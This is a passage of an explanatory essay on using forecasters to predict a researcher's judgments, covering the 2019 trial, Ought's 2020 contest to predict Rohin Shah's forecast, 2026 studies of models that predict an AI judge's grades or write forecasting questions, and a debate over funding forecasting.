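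The reader acknowledged that the method could help someone who doesn't trust herself to evaluate research without bias. This exception may be more important than it sounds, because an employee whose pay depends on a report has a reason to make it persuasive, and a persuasive report on British law can leave out whatever the French courts did better. A forecaster does better by predicting what the researcher will find when she looks for herself. The 2019 briefing weakened this protection, but the method doesn't require a briefing.

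Christiano's scheme is for work that a person can't evaluate unaided. If evaluation were always easy, ordinary human feedback would be enough to train an AI system, and there would be little need for iterated amplification. But Van Nostrand could reach a verdict on each claim in 45 minutes, so the trial used the kind of work where delegation works well and the reader's objection is strongest. As run in 2019, the method was closer to delegation with an unusual pay scheme. The case for calling it more than delegation would be stronger if it handled hundreds of questions and drew on strangers whom nobody had time to interview. Part 1 argues that a platform can admit people without credentials because scoring their work takes so little effort.

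### Is predicting someone a sign of good judgment?

The team also hoped forecasting would help find and train such people. The effective altruism movement had no "driver's license" for good judgment, so newcomers had to write blog posts, meet senior people and pass work trials, all of which favour those who already know how the community works. Student groups could instead predict the conclusions of reports by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, or the figures in the charity evaluator GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models. A commenter on Dai's post had similarly suggested that forums choose new moderators from among the people who best predicted other users' judgments.

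The team went further and argued that a researcher should listen carefully to anyone who predicts her well and still disagrees with her. A reader objected that people often hold beliefs for reasons other than accuracy. A patriotic historian might accurately predict what Van Nostrand would say about British law and reject it out of national pride. As evidence that intelligence is no safeguard, the reader cited a study in which the people who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were also the most prone to reasoning that signals loyalty to their group. An organiser conceded that predicting someone well is only "minor evidence" that a person is worth listening to. That seems about right, though it is a much weaker claim than the team's original one.

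The same reader doubted that the skill would carry over to new subjects. Someone who has learned how Van Nostrand treats economic history may have little idea how she would treat a medical trial, because she would rely on different knowledge and intuitions. The organiser answered that people usually know when they are on unfamiliar ground. He wrote that he could probably predict a friend's views on anthropology while having no idea about the friend's views on British politics. A well-calibrated forecaster would then give a wider curve. The reader replied that such a forecast might be honest but still too vague to be useful. The organiser agreed but thought calibration was a major benefit in itself. Both points hold, but a grantmaker choosing between two proposals needs forecasts precise enough to distinguish them, and well-calibrated forecasts may not be.

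A forecaster could beat Van Nostrand's priors just by widening them, so an organiser looking for talent should at least check who beats a formula that does this automatically. The trial also didn't ask forecasters for their own beliefs, so there is no data on whether the good predictors who disagreed with her were right. A later trial could collect those beliefs and have her spend ten more hours on the disputed claims. If her views tended to move towards the dissenters' views, that would be a reason to take their disagreement seriously.

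### Are the important questions the hardest to outsource?

Accuracy scores barely change when a crowd fails to identify the one company worth more than all the others. Suppose a venture capitalist would back one company in 100, and the crowd gives every company a 1% chance. Its average log score (base 2) is −0.08, which is close to perfect. A much more useful crowd, which gives the right company 50% and the other 99 companies 1% each, scores −0.02. Nearly all the money depends on that difference of 0.06. Importance weights don't help, because the organiser would have to know in advance which company deserved the large weight.

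Using the forecasts as a filter would help, as the team suggested for reviewing large numbers of factual claims. If the crowd gave ten companies a 10% chance each and the right one was among them, the investor could study those ten and ignore the other 90. But if she chose what to review based on the forecasts, predictors might concentrate on the companies they expected her to pick, a problem Gooen had considered in 2018. She could reduce this problem by also reviewing a few companies at random. The filter would still miss companies whose promise only she could see, and those may be the investments that make her reputation.

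Some questions are hard to give to forecasters. In the comments, the team listed several warning signs, including the need for deep expertise or long discussion to establish what the asker means, and reliance on intuitions that are hard to put into words. Part 1 contrasts the question of how much saving in index funds would benefit future philanthropists with the question of which new ideas could reliably improve the long-term future. Forecasters can give a probability distribution for the first, but the second needs someone to think of the ideas. The forecaster Eli Lifland, quoted in *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, made a similar complaint about AI safety, saying the field most needed "deep research into specific topics rather than shallow guesses".

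In the 2019 trial, the forecasters did no worse on the claims with higher importance weights. This is mildly encouraging, but all the claims came from one history book and were suited to 45 minutes of research, so the trial didn't test the most difficult kind of question. A reader proposed a similar trial with questions ranging from trivial to the most complex that one person could research alone, to see how the crowd's accuracy changed with difficulty.

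## What happened when the idea was tried again, with people and with AI?

The 2019 team had proposed hiding the forecasters' comments from the evaluator in a later trial. In July 2020 Ought ran the best-documented successor, a contest to predict how Rohin Shah would revise a forecast. Shah could see the comments, and the contest offered a separate prize for those that led him to revise the forecast.

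### Predicting Rohin Shah

Shah, an AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wanted to know when most researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, would agree with safety concerns. He made this precise by imagining yearly interviews with 2,000 top AI researchers, the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. At least half of those doing AGI-related work would have to understand the main concerns and agree that some unsolved problem must be solved before anyone builds superintelligent AI. Nobody was going to conduct these interviews, so the answer had to depend on Shah's judgment, much as the claims about British law had depended on Van Nostrand's.

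Shah spent about 30 minutes on his prior. He expected human-level AI in roughly 20 years, with an alarming incident a few years before it and then one to ten years for a consensus to form. Ought expected him to spend another two to five hours on his revised forecast, after reading everyone's comments. The middle row below is what remains after the two figures that Ought reported:

| When most AGI researchers agree | Shah's prior | Shah's revised forecast |
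|---|---|---|
| They already do | 0.1% | 3% |
| Later, but by 2100 | about 65% | 57% |
| After 2100, or never | 35% | 40% |

Ought called the new forecast a bit more optimistic and more uncertain. These figures fit "more uncertain" better than "more optimistic" because the pessimistic end gained the most, though dates within the middle row may also have moved earlier.

Ethan Perez won the $200 prize for the most accurate prediction. Ought ranked the entries by KL divergence, which is the earlier formula for comparing two curves with the sign reversed. Perez started from Shah's prior and assumed that Shah wouldn't change his mind much. He quadrupled the probability for 2020–2022, raised it by 15–20% up to 2040, and cut it by 10% for everything later. The last adjustment went the wrong way, since Shah became more inclined to think agreement would come after 2100 or never. Perez won partly because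 he cut that probability less than the other entrants did.

Perez also disagreed with the forecast he was predicting. He argued in a comment that Shah should push his dates back by about five years, because many researchers whose work matters for AGI study language or vision, where the safety concerns are harder to see. But most other comments were more optimistic than Shah's prior, so Perez predicted that Shah would become more optimistic too. Shah called Perez's argument an important point that he hadn't considered, and lowered his near-term probabilities because of it. The 2019 team had hoped to find people like Perez, who could predict an evaluator and still disagree with him.

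The contest is weak evidence of forecasting skill, though, because there was evidently little for entrants to predict. An entrant who resubmitted Shah's prior unchanged would have scored −0.12, using only the three rows of the table and base-2 logarithms, while the crowd in 2019 averaged about −0.5. The comparison is inexact because three wide rows make any forecast look better than a detailed curve would. The change from 0.1% to 3% was also partly a correction of overconfidence. One entrant doubted that anybody could know enough to justify 0.1%, and Shah agreed that the figure was "way too confident".

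Unlike the 2019 payments, the single prize for the best entry rewarded entrants for maximising their chance of coming first rather than their expected accuracy, because finishing second paid no more than finishing last. The same entrant admitted that he was mostly doing this. Another participant pointed out that the rules also favoured late entries, since a latecomer could read all the comments and place a guess just to one side of a rival's.

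### What changes when forecasters can persuade

For the persuasion prize, also $200, Shah rated each comment from 0 to 5 by how much its reasoning had changed his thinking. Ought then picked the winner in a random draw in which a comment rated 5 was five times as likely to win as one rated 1. Jacob Pfau won, though his comment was not necessarily the most persuasive. The prize gave people a reason to share what they knew, whereas the 2019 scoring rule had discouraged sharing.

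Shah stayed out of the discussion until the contest closed. His later replies show that new considerations often changed his forecast, even when he disagreed with the commenter's numbers. One commenter gave a 50% chance that a global catastrophe would end work on AI safety before 2100. Shah thought 10% was closer but still raised his probability for "after 2100, or never". Surveys in which AI researchers expressed concern about the technology influenced him less, because people can call safety important without understanding the particular problems. He also found it hard to adjust his forecast for considerations he had already weighed, and told one commenter that an explicit probability would have been more useful.

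A forecaster who is allowed to persuade the evaluator can be right by predicting the evaluator's view or by changing it. Suppose an entrant has predicted that Shah will give 10% to "they already do", but Shah seems likely to choose 3%. The entrant can gain by posting every argument for a higher figure and none for a lower one. A rival who predicted 3% has the opposite incentive, so an active contest might produce something like a debate, but one with little activity might reward whoever argues most.

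How much the forecasters' influence on the evaluator matters depends on what the evaluator wants. The 2019 team treated the forecasters' influence on Van Nostrand as contamination. Shah wanted to know what he would think if he had more evidence and had heard more arguments, so being persuaded was part of what he wanted. This influence is more dangerous on questions he never studies. Ought imagined that in real use he would examine one question in ten and, for the other nine, skim the main arguments and adopt the predicted forecast. Forecasters would then have to judge whether he would have seen through a misleading argument, and on those nine questions nobody would find out whether they were right. The contest covered one question, which Shah did study, so it could not test this risk or show whether the method would save him any time.

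### Other attempts with people

*Amplified forecasting* (2020), a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked forecasters to predict Buck Shlegeris's "informed prediction" of the computing power used in the largest machine-learning training run before 2030. Shlegeris had co-written the 2018 paper on iterated amplification. The question was open from 30 June to 8 July, and 23 forecasters took part. Their median was 12.3 on the question's scale, with the middle half of the combined forecast between 9.0 and 16.4. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, giving no reason in the entry, and so never scored the forecasts. The episode illustrates a practical weakness of the method. Unlike ordinary forecasting questions, which depend on events, this kind depends on a particular busy person delivering a usable verdict on time.

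The original trial was well received. When LessWrong's members reviewed the site's 2019 posts, one called it the most serious attempt they knew of to amplify someone's reasoning in this way, though "only a baby step". Another praised the method but wasn't very surprised by the results. Among voters with at least 1,000 karma, the site's reputation points, the team's results post tied for 84th place. The reviewers wanted others to build on the work, and the team had offered to advise anyone who wanted to run a similar trial on Foretold and to fund their forecasters. Ought took up the idea but used its own forecasting tool, Elicit.

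*Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* later proposed using the method for grantmaking. Forecasters would predict what evaluators would say about a project several years after it had received a certain amount of money. This is close to what the 2019 team had in mind, but choosing projects to evaluate at random would cost far more. Van Nostrand could judge any claim in 45 minutes, but nobody can evaluate the results of a grant that was never made. To learn whether unfavorable forecasts were right, a funder would have to fund a few unpromising projects at random.

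### Models that predict an AI judge

In a 2018 post, Gooen had foreseen that machines might do the predicting. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, tested whether a language model can predict, before writing an answer, the grade another model will give that answer. They wanted a small model on a phone to be able to answer the questions for which it predicted a good grade and pass the rest to a larger model.

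The researchers tested eleven models on five sets of questions covering medicine, factual knowledge, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university-level exams. Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, read all the models' answers to a question together, along with the reference answer where there was one, and graded each "great", "ok" or "bad". Given only the question, the larger models that reason step by step often predicted their grades fairly well. Smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse.

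Ashley and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a "report card" in the prompt, which listed the model's most common grade on each set of questions. The other was further training on examples in which they had replaced the model's wrong predictions with the grades it had actually received. They reported mean gains of up to 55% from report cards and up to 52% from training. These figures measure how much more often a model predicted its grade correctly than it had without help, not whether its answers improved.

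The 52% is also the best result among four models, from Llama 3.2 1B, whose accuracy rose by an average of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 over the five sets. Accuracy rose by 0.24 and 0.07 for two larger Llama models and fell slightly for MobileLLM 0.9B, the smallest model tested.

Much of the gain could come from learning only which grade a model usually gets. If a small model gets "bad" on 90% of mathematics questions, it can predict its grade correctly 90% of the time by always saying "bad". A report card makes this strategy obvious. Ashley and colleagues noted that their trained predictors did best for small models, whose grades were more concentrated. A fairer baseline would be a rule that always predicts the most common grade, just as a flat curve would have been a useful baseline in 2019. Knowing its usual grade is enough for a model to decide when to call a larger one, but it is little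 evidence that a predictor understands how the judge thinks.

An AI judge is also much easier to predict than a researcher. It grades thousands of answers using one rubric, so there is plenty of training data, and it doesn't spend 45 minutes on research that could turn up something unexpected, such as a book about French courts. A closer test of the 2019 idea, which the *RPRA* experiments don't attempt, would give a model a researcher's earlier work and quick first estimates, then ask it to predict her conclusions about new claims before she had studied them.

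### Models that write questions and predict events

The 2019 team worried, among other things, about the effort of writing clear questions, especially for strangers who shared none of its context. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents that could search the web. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other agents then checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to settle automatically. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained.

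A human expert carefully settled 100 of the agents' 1,499 questions and found that three should be annulled because nobody could settle them fairly. From this the researchers estimated an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the agents were probably at least as good as Metaculus's human question writers but not certainly better. The agents also settled questions, with an error rate of about 5%. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so settling all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

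This largely answers the complaint about cost, but only for questions that a public event will settle. The checking agents threw out anything that looked ambiguous. They would surely have thrown out the claim about Britain's legal climate, which is the kind of question the 2019 method was meant for. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* also raised the concern that a question may not capture what people care about, and clear wording doesn't guarantee that it does.

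One experiment is relevant to iterated amplification because the researchers had models split some of the questions into smaller ones before forecasting. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Splitting improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is modest, but it comes from real-world questions, whereas Christiano and his co-authors had tested their scheme on puzzles that came with a way to split them.

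AI forecasters have improved quickly, but in the latest direct comparisons they still trailed the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though in one contest the gap could have been chance. In May 2026 the professionals still led every individual bot on Metaculus's leaderboard, but AI forecasters had overtaken the general public. Claims that models had matched superforecasters came mostly from tests on questions whose outcomes were already known, where a model may have found the answer in its training data or search results. Extrapolations of the trend have AI catching up in November 2026 on one benchmark and June 2027 on another, so the May ranking may already be out of date.

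Being good at predicting events doesn't make a model good at predicting a judge's opinions, or the other way round. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment in which Metaculus adjusted a model's instructions until its forecasts agreed better with those of the site's human crowd. The adjusted version was then worse at predicting what would happen, averaging 2.76 points per question on about 350 live questions, compared with 4.71 for the original.

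If models could predict a researcher's judgments as well as people did, forecasting would cost much less. The top fifteen bots in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 per question, and a trained model would not require the prizes that encourage people to forecast honestly and keep participating. Most of the cost would then come from having the evaluator judge a random sample, whereas in 2019 the forecasters alone cost more than she did.

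### Is forecasting worth funding?

Philanthropic grants from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the EA Long-Term Future Fund paid for the 2019 trial. In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued against such grants in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, which puts effective altruists' spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million and finds few tangible results. By contrast, the critic argued, funders of other causes can point to hens freed from cages or malaria deaths prevented. In the critic's view, forecasting is a tool without a clear problem to solve, and it survives because it is an enjoyable game that feels like useful work. The critic also argued that if forecasting were really valuable, funders would spend less on platforms and more on forecasts of important questions.

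The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs expert panels, shared many of these concerns but thought the work had influenced important decisions, including AI companies' safety policies. Most of the details were confidential, but his public examples included a tournament that had helped inspire a large funder's call for better AI benchmarks. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure. Another reader objected that influencing a decision does not necessarily improve it, and the chief executive agreed. In a related discussion, *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, one contributor wanted to move forecasting funding to other work on reasoning and decision-making. The question of what evidence would be enough also came up.

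The critic has the stronger argument about the public evidence, though there may well be private benefits. The criticism that forecasting is a tool without a problem applies less to the 2019 method, because that method started from a real shortage of trusted researchers' time. But neither that trial nor Ought's contest showed that anyone made a better decision as a result.

Part of the trouble may be that forecasting projects mainly deliver probabilities. Some forecasters argue that the facts, reasons and models behind a forecast are often worth more. A tournament with 30 to 50 questions leaves little time to develop them, and an executive who receives a bare probability may not know what to do with it. Knowing the reasons also helps when combining forecasts. Suppose three people start from even odds and each put a claim at 70%. A plain average of their forecasts is 70%, which is about right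 if they all relied on the same book. But if each found independent evidence, the odds multiply to 343 to 27, or about 93%.

Shah had said before the contest that he was more interested in understanding what would influence the answer than in the answer itself. Several comments helped him with this by raising considerations he had missed. He still wanted commenters to give probabilities, because without a number he couldn't tell how much a familiar argument was supposed to change his view.
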